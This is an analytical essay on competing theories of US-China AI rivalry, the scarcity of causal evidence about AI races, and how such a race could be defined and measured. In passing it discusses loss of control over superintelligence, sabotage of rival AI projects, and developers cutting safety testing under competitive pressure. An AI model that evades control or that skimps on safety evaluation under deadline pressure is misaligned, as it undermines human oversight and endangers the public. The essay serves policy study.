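# Judging theories of AI competition between states when evidence is scarce

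## Theories of AI competition between states

AI competition between states is rivalry among governments to gain an advantage by developing, controlling or using artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main rivals, and most of the literature is about them. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed American officials and technology companies, many of whom have since described the two countries as being in a race. The title of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan includes the words "Winning the Race".

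Calling AI development a competition between states claims very little, but calling it a race claims that states are speeding it up because they fear a rival will get ahead. In an arms race, two or more states build up their militaries abnormally fast in response to each other. Political scientists usually identify arms races by the growth of military spending. People who use these terms interchangeably often disagree about what drives the rivalry, and therefore about what a government should do about it. Five theories account for most of these views.

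### Military competition as a security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself may make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in turn, and both sides may end up worse off than before. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. John Herz described it in 1950, and in 1978 Robert Jervis gave the definition that most scholars now quote. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applied the concept to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military AI spending was too small to make an arms race, but he thought the security dilemma was real.

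Scharre's main case is speed. Machines react faster than people, so an army that hands more decisions to software gains time over one that does not. The slower army must then automate too, even if the software decides badly. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if rivals field fully automated weapons that decide faster, "even if they're bad". Once both sides have automated, neither has an edge, and each has a reason to go further. At some point the fighting may move too fast for commanders to limit or end it. Scharre compares this to high-frequency share trading, which has contributed to sudden "flash crashes". Financial regulators can force a halt when prices move too quickly, but no authority above states can do the same in a war.

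Scharre himself, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, points out a gap in the argument. Making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking, so any harm comes from how the rival responds. Showing that a security dilemma exists therefore requires evidence that one state is building military AI and that the other is reacting to it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add a difficulty specific to AI. AI capability cannot be counted, even roughly, the way missiles and aircraft can. Two governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same balance of power, and both might enter a war expecting to win.

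Scharre wants states to test military AI properly before fielding it, to keep people in control of the use of force, and to let rivals see that they are doing both. He does not advise states to give up military AI. Spending on safety research would persuade a rival more than a declaration would. He also wants officials to stop announcing an arms race, because doing so gives other armies a reason to hurry.

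### A race for decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Some writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could establish lasting dominance over all its rivals.

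*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning. Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress depends on how good those systems are, so whoever has the better ones improves faster and a small lead widens. The leader then uses its AI to develop drone swarms, a missile defence that works, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces. With these it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes permanently. This assumes that the leader can control the superintelligence it has built.

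The best-known advocate is the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he draws an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a comparable advantage, and that a few months might be enough in a very fast take-off. He also thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the state that was behind, because AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers.

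He concludes from this that the United States and its allies must win by a clear margin. He argues that they should build computing and power capacity on a vast scale and secure their laboratories against Chinese theft. A two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let them pause for safety work at the critical moment. Once victory was certain, they could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

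In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) agree that superintelligence could bring a "strategic monopoly" on power, but they reject a race to build it. They expect that a rival would see such a project coming and sabotage it, by hacking, by tampering with the model's training or, as a last resort, by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want governments to preserve it by leaving data centres open to attack but far from cities, and by making clear in advance what would provoke which response. They argue that a government crash programme, like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress in 2024, would invite attack instead of making it irrelevant.

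Critics dispute different steps in the theory. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could deliver a reliable disarming strike on a nuclear power, because the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep them off networks. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that a lead would last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same type four months later. This is good evidence about a period when people still did most AI research, but weaker evidence about the period the theory concerns, when AI does the research. Rendall and colleagues think the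 current role of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of that shift. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish and that chips and electricity would soon limit progress. Nobody has yet observed a full feedback loop, so both sides are extrapolating.

### Competition over adoption

People use a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across the whole economy, and its benefits come from wide adoption. If AI is such a technology, the country that trains the best model gains rather little unless its factories, hospitals, offices and armed forces use AI. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army after its invention, then matters most.

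The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed this theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Knowledge of an invention crosses borders fairly easily, but the ability to use it spreads much more slowly because firms have to reorganise their work and find skilled people. A country with a broad base of competent engineers therefore adopts the invention sooner and more widely than one with a few brilliant laboratories. Its productivity grows faster, the difference compounds over decades, and its economic strength eventually gives it military strength. Scharre reasons similarly about the long run, noting that output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, both early industrialisers, between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia it rose by 7 per cent.

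A government that believed this would fund technical education, help smaller firms get computing power, and worry less about current model rankings. Chinese policy looks much like this. The AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, aims to bring AI into many industries and does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, offered a similar American theory when he defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His goal is about sales abroad, while Ding's theory is about use at home, and a country could do well at one and badly at the other.

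Adoption theorists and believers in decisive advantage disagree mainly about how quickly AI will shift power between states. Electricity took decades to raise productivity much. But if AI research speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the contest may be over before the engineers a country is now training graduate.

### A race that firms and domestic politics drive

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, say in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI, while China concentrates on adoption.

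On this theory, the rivalry between states results from competition between AI companies for investors and customers. To stay ahead, the companies need electricity, government contracts and training data, and they want few rules. By pointing to a foreign enemy, they can present each of these as a matter of national security. Transformer reports, for example, that OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan invoked China in support of every proposal. Politicians who do not want to be blamed for "losing" to China then go along. The article draws on a longer paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

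The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that companies first used talk of a race to fend off regulation, including a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms. More recently, they have used it to gain direct state support and a status as firms too strategically important to fail. AI Now wants the public to challenge this course. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the US government to act on what they see as strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks.

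Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it. A company can also profit from a claim that is true, so showing who gains from the story does not show that it is false. That requires evidence about what China is doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke provide some, finding no sign of a major Chinese state investment in a crash programme for AGI.

### Trading safety for speed

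Because testing takes time, two close rivals can each gain ground by testing less, and each has reason to suspect the other of doing so. Both may then release systems that neither would have released without a competitor. Game theorists have built formal models of this tradeoff between speed and testing. The theory applies to companies as well as to armies and governments.

Scharre calls the military form a "race to the bottom" on safety. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that a deadline can push testing aside. But the deadline was for funding and had little to do with a foreign rival, so the case doesn't support the theory's other claim, that rivalry between states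 creates such pressure. Scharre also says that armies have a strong reason of their own to want weapons that work.

The stakes are larger for superintelligence. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of ten per cent or more of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind. Some officials already speak in these terms. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defence, as saying that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match those of its users. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes legislators who are reluctant to regulate their own companies while a rival country leaves its companies unregulated.

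Most people who hold this theory want common safety standards and a way to verify them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is one of them, and he argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies are already cutting corners. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race it has not clearly joined. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Brundage, comes close to advising the opposite. She thinks the long, uncertain approach to AGI is the dangerous time, because each side guesses what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable.

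### One export rule, five explanations

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Each theory explains why it did so and what should follow.

According to the security dilemma theory, the United States cut off China's supply of advanced chips as a defensive step because it feared Chinese military AI, but China saw this as an attempt to hold it down. China's response is therefore the important part of this account. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

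People who expect a decisive strategic advantage from AGI see the rule as a way to gain time before AGI arrives, since chips were the one input that the United States and its allies could withhold. The dates only partly fit this explanation. According to Transformer, key members of the administration became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the rule. But some of the people who shaped the policy had been thinking about advanced AI for much longer. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford. The theory probably explains the later tightening of controls better than their introduction.

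An adoption theorist would consider the rule irrelevant or even counterproductive. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts a military idea of victory, under which strict controls make sense, with an economic one that is more like securing oil. If the prize is economic, withholding chips matters to the extent that it leaves Chinese firms too little computing power to run AI in daily business. Withholding them may also have led those firms to learn to manage with less. Phenomenal World (2025) judges the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

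An analyst who explains state policy by firms and domestic politics starts by asking who wanted a given rule. Chip controls are an awkward case for this theory, since they lost Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, a huge market. For that reason, AI Now Institute calls the arms race, which once benefited the whole industry, a "double-edged sword" for some of its firms. The usual reply is that the industry is divided. Anthropic, which sells AI models, called for tighter controls, while Nvidia opposed them, and each got a more sympathetic hearing under a different president. That may well be right, but if every possible policy pleases some company, finding a pleased company proves little. Supporting the theory also takes evidence that the company's efforts changed the decision.

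An export rule that lengthens the American lead could help or harm safety. It gives American developers more time to be careful, but it may also convince Beijing that it is in a race and must hurry, which would take that time away. The outcome depends on whether a leader with extra time uses it for safety, and that cannot be determined from the text of the rule.

### Which theories can be true together

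More than one theory of AI competition between states can be right at once, because different theories may fit different areas. Armies might be caught in a security dilemma over automated weapons while the wider economic contest depended on adoption. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, studies how rivalry will shape the values built into AI. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he likewise finds that his models are "not mutually exclusive", because different areas of AI may follow different ones. Companies and governments can also race at the same time. In a Hoover Institution working paper (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson counts two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

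The security dilemma and the safety trade-off are the easiest theories to combine. A state that fears a rival hurries, and so spends less time on testing. The domestic theory can explain how that fear begins. A company might exaggerate a Chinese threat to win a contract, the government might respond with a crash programme, and China might then begin its own, creating a real race even though the original threat was exaggerated.

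The theories still conflict over whether a lead in AI lasts. A lead cannot compound until rivals are helpless if it spreads to them within months, as the adoption theory supposes. Both claims can be true only at different times, with diffusion deciding the outcome until AI takes over AI research and leads compounding after that. The theories also disagree about whether anyone could control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner admits that it may go badly wrong, but his plan works only if the winner can control what it has built. Those who expect humanity to lose control, the outcome that Rendall and colleagues fear most, think that no state would win.

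"Whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate" is a conditional claim about the future, so someone can accept it and still doubt that the United States and China are racing to AGI now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that this race is happening, as do Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. Aschenbrenner did not claim in 2024 that China was already racing; he wrote about what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". Evidence that China has other priorities therefore counts heavily against the claim that a race is on, but hardly at all against the claim that being first would be decisive.

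### Three standards

A theory of AI competition between states contains several kinds of claim, which need separate judgments. The theory is empirically sound if its mechanism operates and states behave as it implies. Its policy prescriptions should be judged by whether following them would achieve the intended result and whether that result would justify the drawbacks, even if the theory turns out to be wrong. Its normative implications concern values: whose interests count, what a government would be permitted to do, and who would carry the risk.

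Arbel and Tokson similarly call the race idea flawed as a description and, separately, "normatively defective". But most of what they put under the second heading is harm they expect racing to do to safety and nuclear deterrence, and evidence could overturn those predictions. They also call the unprovoked use of a superweapon against a peaceful competitor a "moral abomination", which is a value judgement that would stand even if the attack succeeded.

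A theory can be sound and still yield bad advice. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both believe that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner infers that America should build it first, while Hendrycks and his co-authors infer that trying would bring sabotage or war. At most one of these policies is wise. Even if the shared premise is true, which one, if either, depends on how a threatened rival would behave. Advice can also be good when the theory behind it is wrong. Training more engineers would probably benefit a country even if Ding were mistaken about the rise of great powers, and armies should test their AI whether or not Scharre is right about the security dilemma.

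People can also accept a theory's factual claims and reject its values. Arbel and Tokson observe that to win a military AI race in any lasting sense, a state would have to conquer its rival, wreck its capacity for AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. A reader in Beijing, Delhi or Brussels could agree that superintelligence would make this possible and that the plan would work, and still deny that any country has the right to do it. Aschenbrenner's answer is that democracies correct their mistakes and dictatorships lock them in. That is an argument about political values, which can't be settled by counting chips or models.

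The hardest case for the three standards is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Suppose that no race existed when American officials began to speak of one, and that their policies then started it. Researchers would later find two states speeding up for fear of each other and correctly report that the theory fits the facts, even though the officials who acted on it had helped create the danger they warned about.

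## Why credible evidence on AI races is scarce

People have written a great deal about AI competition between states, but few have tested whether fear of a rival makes a government speed up. In *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI and international security, Zwetsloot (2018) noted that there was not yet much research on what causes an AI race, what follows from one, or whether one was taking place. The syllabus listed three early papers, a mathematical model and two essays, with a warning that none went very deep. Many more papers have appeared since, but most of the obstacles to testing the idea remain. Money and effort could remove some of them.

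### What the literature consists of

In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed writing on the supposed "AI cold war" between the two countries. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for that phrase, checked headlines and then contents, and dropped works about business or about other pairs of states, such as the United States and Russia. That left 62 publications from 2024 or earlier. Policy papers that use the phrase were too numerous for a systematic search, so He and Heeks hand-picked documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. A search for "AI cold war" mostly finds work by people who have a view about the phrase, and would miss a study that measured Chinese military procurement without using it.

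*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, then followed up reference lists. Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, engaged with a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. Requiring recommendations makes sense for a review of policy lessons, but it would exclude a careful test of whether the analogy holds if that test offered no advice.

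*AI Technologies and International Relations* (Bode, 2024) briefly reviews the wider field of international relations and identifies four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Bode says that much of this work applies familiar concepts to AI. One of the newer themes is work that goes "beyond the AI arms race". *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, a 2025 forum in the journal *Geopolitics*, is an example. It rejects the metaphor of a single arms race and examines military doctrine, supply chains and shifting alliances. Such work can help researchers ask better questions, but it does not show whether China raised a budget because the United States did.

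It is hard to say how much of this literature is empirical. He and Heeks group works by whether they accept or criticise the cold war narrative, Hatz groups them by governance problem, and Bode groups them by theme. None of these groupings separates works that test a claim from works that argue for one, so the totals of 62 and 43 show only how many works cover a topic.

Critics of the cold war narrative who use data mostly compare capabilities. One work that He and Heeks cite counts 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. Another compares patents and the market value of firms, which He and Heeks give as $9.8 billion for the United States and $1.5 billion for China in 2020. Those figures must be in trillions, since Apple alone was worth about $2 trillion that year. These comparisons help to judge whether Americans have exaggerated China's strength, but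 they don't show whether either government acted because of the other.

Much of the evidence in Hatz's 43 works concerns technologies other than AI. Scholars have studied the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the space race. Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, but they could reach that conclusion from the definition of an arms race without measuring anything.

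### One pair of states, and no outcomes yet

The United States and China dominate the subject, and their governments have treated AI as a contest for only about a decade. In 2017, Beijing released its AI plan and the first Trump administration named China a "strategic competitor" in its National Security Strategy. Relations worsened quickly. If American spending on AI rose afterwards, the Chinese plan, the general hostility and the progress of the technology could each explain it. Researchers have no second pair of superpowers, equally hostile but without AI, to compare with these two.

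Researchers can get more evidence from the one pair by studying its decisions separately, such as a budget or an export rule, although the same officials often make several of them for the same reasons. Past arms races add more cases, but a statistical test needs many. Researchers could also study smaller powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that research on advanced AI and war has looked almost exclusively at great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946, so there are many cases to study. But most of the states in these wars buy or adapt AI that others have built, and how they use it is weak evidence about a contest to build the most advanced systems.

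The outcomes that people worry about most, a war over AI or one state's lasting dominance, have not happened, but a decade without them is weak evidence that they won't. If the chance of such a war were 10 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 35 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 90 per cent. Ten years of peace are therefore only about two and a half times as probable at the lower risk as at the higher one, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the risk. Kempkey and colleagues make a similar point about the Cold War. They think the risk of its proxy conflicts becoming a war between great powers was high throughout, and they credit crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded, with preventing one.

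Nothing can remedy this before the event, and governments have to decide before then. Researchers can, however, study the steps that would come first. Kempkey and colleagues break the risk that a small war draws in great powers into factors and multiply them: how often small wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often the fighting then escalates, and how often attempts to calm it fail. This shows where to look for evidence but does not supply it. They rate the factors by judgement and predict only the direction in which each will move, not how far. They decline to set up a similar formula for the risk of losing control of AI because the numbers would be falsely precise.

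### Secrecy, private data and a technology nobody can count

Military AI programmes are often classified, which biases the available evidence as well as limiting it. States have the most reason to hide the programmes that would most alarm their rivals, and those programmes matter most to the theory of the security dilemma. Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", supposed Soviet leads that did not exist.

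Governments may also know things that scholars don't. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. A scholar in 1944 with only public sources would have seen no American bomb programme and no reason for Stalin to want one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report no public signs of a Chinese crash programme for AGI. This is evidence against such a programme, but weaker than it would be if the programme had to run in the open. How much weaker depends on what the programme would need. A government could easily hide a decision to give one laboratory priority, but it would struggle to completely hide tens of thousands of advanced chips and the power to run them. Archives will eventually help, usually after decades. Until then, researchers have procurement notices, satellite images of data centres, and leaks.

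Companies hold much of the relevant evidence. They know how much computing power a model took to train, how good their unreleased models are, and how long they tested a system before selling it. Outsiders learn what companies choose to publish or what people tell reporters. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some safety testers say they now get far less time to study models before release. Their testimony is useful for judging the theory that competitors trade safety for speed, but it doesn't specify how much testing time has fallen, and Axios also blames the soaring cost of computing. Governments could fix this more easily than most of the other problems by making companies report when testing began and ended, though an American rule would not cover companies that operate only in China.

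Even a researcher with full access would have to decide what to count. Before the First World War, British and German naval planners could count each other's battleships. Hatz lists the usual reasons AI is different: it has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the development. Software can also be copied at almost no cost, and much the same model may analyze hospital scans and drone footage. Military spending, the usual sign of an arms race, does not cover most of this.

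People also disagree about what the contest is. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, describes a framing of national AI competition as a "pentathlon" of five races, including a race to AGI, a race to turn AI into military power and a race to adopt it across the economy. A country can lead in one and trail in another. He and Heeks cite a count of notable models in which China ranks second in the world, and a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI in which it ranks 23rd. Rankings that combine such indicators have their own flaws. Measuring a single contest is a partial remedy. Chips can at least be counted because they are physical objects, though smuggling and hoarding limit how accurate the count can be.

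### When beliefs about a race affect the race

Even with good figures showing that AI spending in both countries rose year after year, a researcher couldn't tell from the figures alone why it rose, because several explanations would produce the same pattern. Each government may be reacting to the other. Both may be reacting to something else, such as the success of ChatGPT, which showed governments what the technology could do. Or officials in one country may have reacted to a threat that existed mainly in newspapers, and the other country may then have reacted to them.

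Talk of an "AI cold war" is hard to separate from events, because belief in one is now among the causes of the policies that people cite as proof of it. He and Heeks trace the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired*, which referred to an essay by Henry Kissinger and a White House meeting on AI. By the middle of that year, according to a passage they quote, talk of an arms race was already pervasive in the American media. The United States later restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese government denounced a "cold war mentality" and promised to retaliate, and He and Heeks think these complaints probably helped to make the narrative popular.

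The order in which states act is limited evidence of which one is responding to the other, because governments act on what they expect. A ministry that expects sanctions, for example, may stockpile chips before they are imposed. The best evidence is a record of what officials believed when they decided, and whether they would have done the same regardless of the other state. Minutes, internal memos and early drafts can show this. Interviews are available sooner, but officials who took part have reasons to remember a decision as a necessary response to a threat.

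### Slow journals, unread sources and interested authors

AI also moves faster than academic publishing. The 62 publications in He and Heeks's review run only to 2024, so they miss one of the better pieces of evidence on how long a technical lead lasts, DeepSeek's quick response in January 2025 to OpenAI's o1. Preprints and think-tank papers appear sooner, and the field relies on them heavily, but they get less outside checking. Older work is still useful on historical questions, such as how officials reacted to a Chinese plan in 2017, though later archives may allow better answers. Statements about who is ahead go out of date within months, so it helps to check the date of the data first, which may be a year or two older than the paper.

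A bigger weakness, and one that is easier to fix, is that few Western researchers read Chinese. Hatz's review covers only works in English, and the search in He and Heeks used an English phrase that Beijing officially rejects. Zwetsloot warned in 2018 that the syllabus's readings were heavily skewed towards a Western perspective; its introductory readings on China were a translation of the 2017 plan and three works from American and British institutions. Several of the theories depend on what Chinese leaders fear and intend, and scholars who have only a handful of translated documents will cite the same ones repeatedly. Someone who can't read the rest can't tell whether an aggressive article by an officer reflects policy or one person's opinion. Machine translation has made the texts easy to read, but judging how much authority an author has takes years of training in Chinese politics, which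 governments and universities could pay for.

Critics in He and Heeks' review say, as AI Now does, that talk of an AI race serves technology firms, and they say it also serves defence contractors. The Pentagon has awarded contracts worth billions of dollars to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but these contracts are not evidence that lobbying by such firms has changed policy.

Critics of the race also have interests. Advocates of international cooperation hope that China is not racing, and people who study a danger rarely conclude that it deserves less study. Kempkey and colleagues end by calling for more research on their own neglected subject, though they may well be right.

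Funders' interests can distort the evidence even when every author is honest, because funders influence which questions researchers ask. A defence ministry will be more willing to pay for a study of how to win a race than for a study of whether the race exists. Disclosing funding helps readers allow for this. Funders with no stake in the answer would help more, as would researchers who published their methods before seeing the data.

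### Tracing one number to its source

When measurements are rare, people repeat the few they find. Longterm Wiki is an online knowledge base about AI risk with machine-written summaries. Its page *AI Development Racing Dynamics* attributes to RAND an estimate that competitive pressure has shortened safety evaluations by 40 to 60 per cent "across major AI labs since 2023". If that were true, it would be some of the best evidence available that competition makes developers less careful.

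The page has no footnotes, and the link attached to the claim leads to *Extending Russia* (2019), a RAND study that Dobbins, Cohen and colleagues wrote for the US Army. It is about how to strain Russia's economy, armed forces and government, with chapters on oil exports, sanctions and troop deployments. It came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so it cannot contain an estimate of what AI companies have done since 2023.

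RAND has also published a report on the race to AGI, which sets out a mathematical model that policymakers can use to compare strategies. The model starts from assumptions about how competitors behave and does not measure how long companies spend on tests. No RAND publication with the estimate of 40 to 60 per cent has been found.

The number looks more credible as it is repeated. *Racing Dynamics*, a longer write-up from the same knowledge base, calls it RAND's "independent estimate" and uses it to confirm a table of testing times, in which a first safety evaluation falls from 12–16 weeks before ChatGPT to 4–6 weeks after it. It cites an "existing knowledge base page" for the table. Longterm Wiki's page has the same table alongside the RAND claim, so the two supposedly independent findings come from one place. That page credits the table to companies' public safety reports, but *Racing Dynamics*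 calls it "internal lab data". The smallest reduction in Longterm Wiki's table is 68 per cent, well outside the range that is supposed to confirm it.

Some evaluations may have become shorter, as the testers who spoke to Axios suggest, but the percentage should not count as evidence until someone produces a source for it. Even a reliable figure would only describe companies, and showing that rivalry between states caused the change would require further evidence.

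### Scarce data or scarce evidence of causes

A fair objection is that AI competition is one of the better documented subjects in world politics. Armies publish procurement notices, chipmakers report their sales, and databases index papers and patents by country. Companies announce their models, often with test results, and many Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. Researchers can use these sources to tell which country trains more of the leading models, which publishes more papers, and roughly how far apart the best systems are.

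The objection holds for descriptive claims, but the claim that states are racing is about causes. To test it, a researcher has to estimate what the United States would have done if China had posed no threat, and what China would have done if the United States had posed none. A complete list of the AI chips in both countries would not be enough, because it would not show whether the buyers were responding to the rival state, their customers or a domestic competitor.

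*Racing Dynamics* is an example of how easily the two kinds of evidence get confused. It presents the launch of ChatGPT as a "natural experiment" for measuring the effects of racing. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar group, so researchers can compare the two. The launch of ChatGPT left no unaffected group to compare. Its success brought in customers, investors and new competitors at the same time, while the models and the tests they needed were also changing. Even if someone had measured shorter evaluations after November 2022, any of these changes could have caused them. The launch was also a commercial event, and no government took part in it.

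More data would still help if it showed how decisions were made, but such records are scarce. Most of the available evidence records results, such as the drone software an army bought or the model a company released. A procurement notice shows a purchase, while a ministry's memo might show the reason for it. Two drafts of the same budget, written before and after news of a rival's advance, might show how much the news affected the budget.

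Surprises are the best place to look for such differences, because nobody had time to prepare for them. DeepSeek's model release on 20 January 2025 surprised many in Washington, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call". A researcher could compare American agencies' plans before and after the release, but Trump returned to office the same day, so any change in American policy that winter could have come from the Chinese model or from the new president. Drafts that the incoming team wrote before the inauguration might help separate the two causes, which public data on chips and models cannot do.

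## Defining an AI race and measuring it

The claim that there is an AI race is hard to disprove without more detail. A believer can say that China is catching up if it releases a better model, or that it will now have to hurry if the model is worse. To make the claim testable, an analyst has to specify the states, the activity that is speeding up, the period, and how large an increase would be abnormal. The analyst also has to decide which result would count against the claim, preferably before looking at the figures.

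The claim that the United States and China will each raise military spending by more than 10 per cent a year after inflation from 2026 to 2028 can be tested. It is false if either country's spending grows by only 7 per cent a year. But military spending may still be a poor measure of what most people mean by an AI race. This is a problem of measurement validity, the degree to which an indicator captures what a researcher wants to measure. Private companies pay for most of the work towards AGI, so a researcher could know both defence budgets exactly and learn little about a race to build it.

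### Four claims in one phrase

Some people who say that states are in an AI race mean that the states' military spending is growing abnormally fast. The indicator is the yearly growth, after inflation, of each state's military spending and, where figures exist, of its military spending on AI. The claim is false if either state's spending is growing at its usual rate.

Others mean that governments are trying to build AGI as fast as they can. A suitable indicator is the computing power that a government funds or directs towards training the most capable general models. A country's total computing power is too broad a measure, since much of it runs chatbots and search engines for customers. A budget line labelled "AGI" isn't enough evidence either, because the programme might pay for hospital software. The claim is false for a country whose government funds other uses of AI and leaves the largest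 models to investors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke applied a similar test when they looked for a Chinese crash programme.

Measuring a contest over adoption requires another indicator, such as the share of firms or army units that routinely use AI for a particular task. Researchers would have to ask the same question in both countries. Rising use would not be enough to establish a contest, since people also adopt useful technology when no government is competing over it. Researchers would also need evidence that each government is trying to spread AI faster than its rival.

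The remaining claim is that one state is reacting to another, doing more or acting sooner than it would have if the rival had done less. The best indicator is a change in a government's plans after it gets news of the rival. This claim is the closest to the meaning of "AI race" used here, and the other three can be true without it. For example, two armies might both buy drones because they have watched the war in Ukraine, without either responding to the other.

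People often use evidence for one claim to support another. A survey showing that Chinese factories use a lot of AI is evidence about adoption, but it has almost no bearing on whether China is sprinting to AGI. It could even be evidence against a sprint if the factories are using chips that a crash programme would need.

### Scharre's spending test

The claim about military spending is the easiest to test, because political scientists have worked on it for decades. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. The growth had to result from the military competition itself rather than domestic causes. Wallace applied the term only to states with roughly comparable capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depended heavily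 on each other.

According to Scharre, Wallace put the historical average growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, by Wallace's definition, spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 per cent. Other scholars use a different threshold or give no number, but most of them look for an unusually rapid build-up.

Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policies, but that spending was nowhere near high enough for an arms race. He based this on an outside estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion. The estimate covers only the United States, but an arms race requires both sides to be building up, so low spending by one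 side is enough to rule it out.

This argument is missing a step, because Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth and 0.7 per cent is a share of a budget, and a small share can grow very fast. The share does show how little AI could add to the growth of the whole budget. For AI alone to lift growth in a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, from $5 billion to $40 billion. In 2021 that would have seemed absurd, but five years later the Pentagon asked for an even larger increase for a single office.

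### The 2026 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software for coordinating them. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The Pentagon's total request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the previous year's budget.

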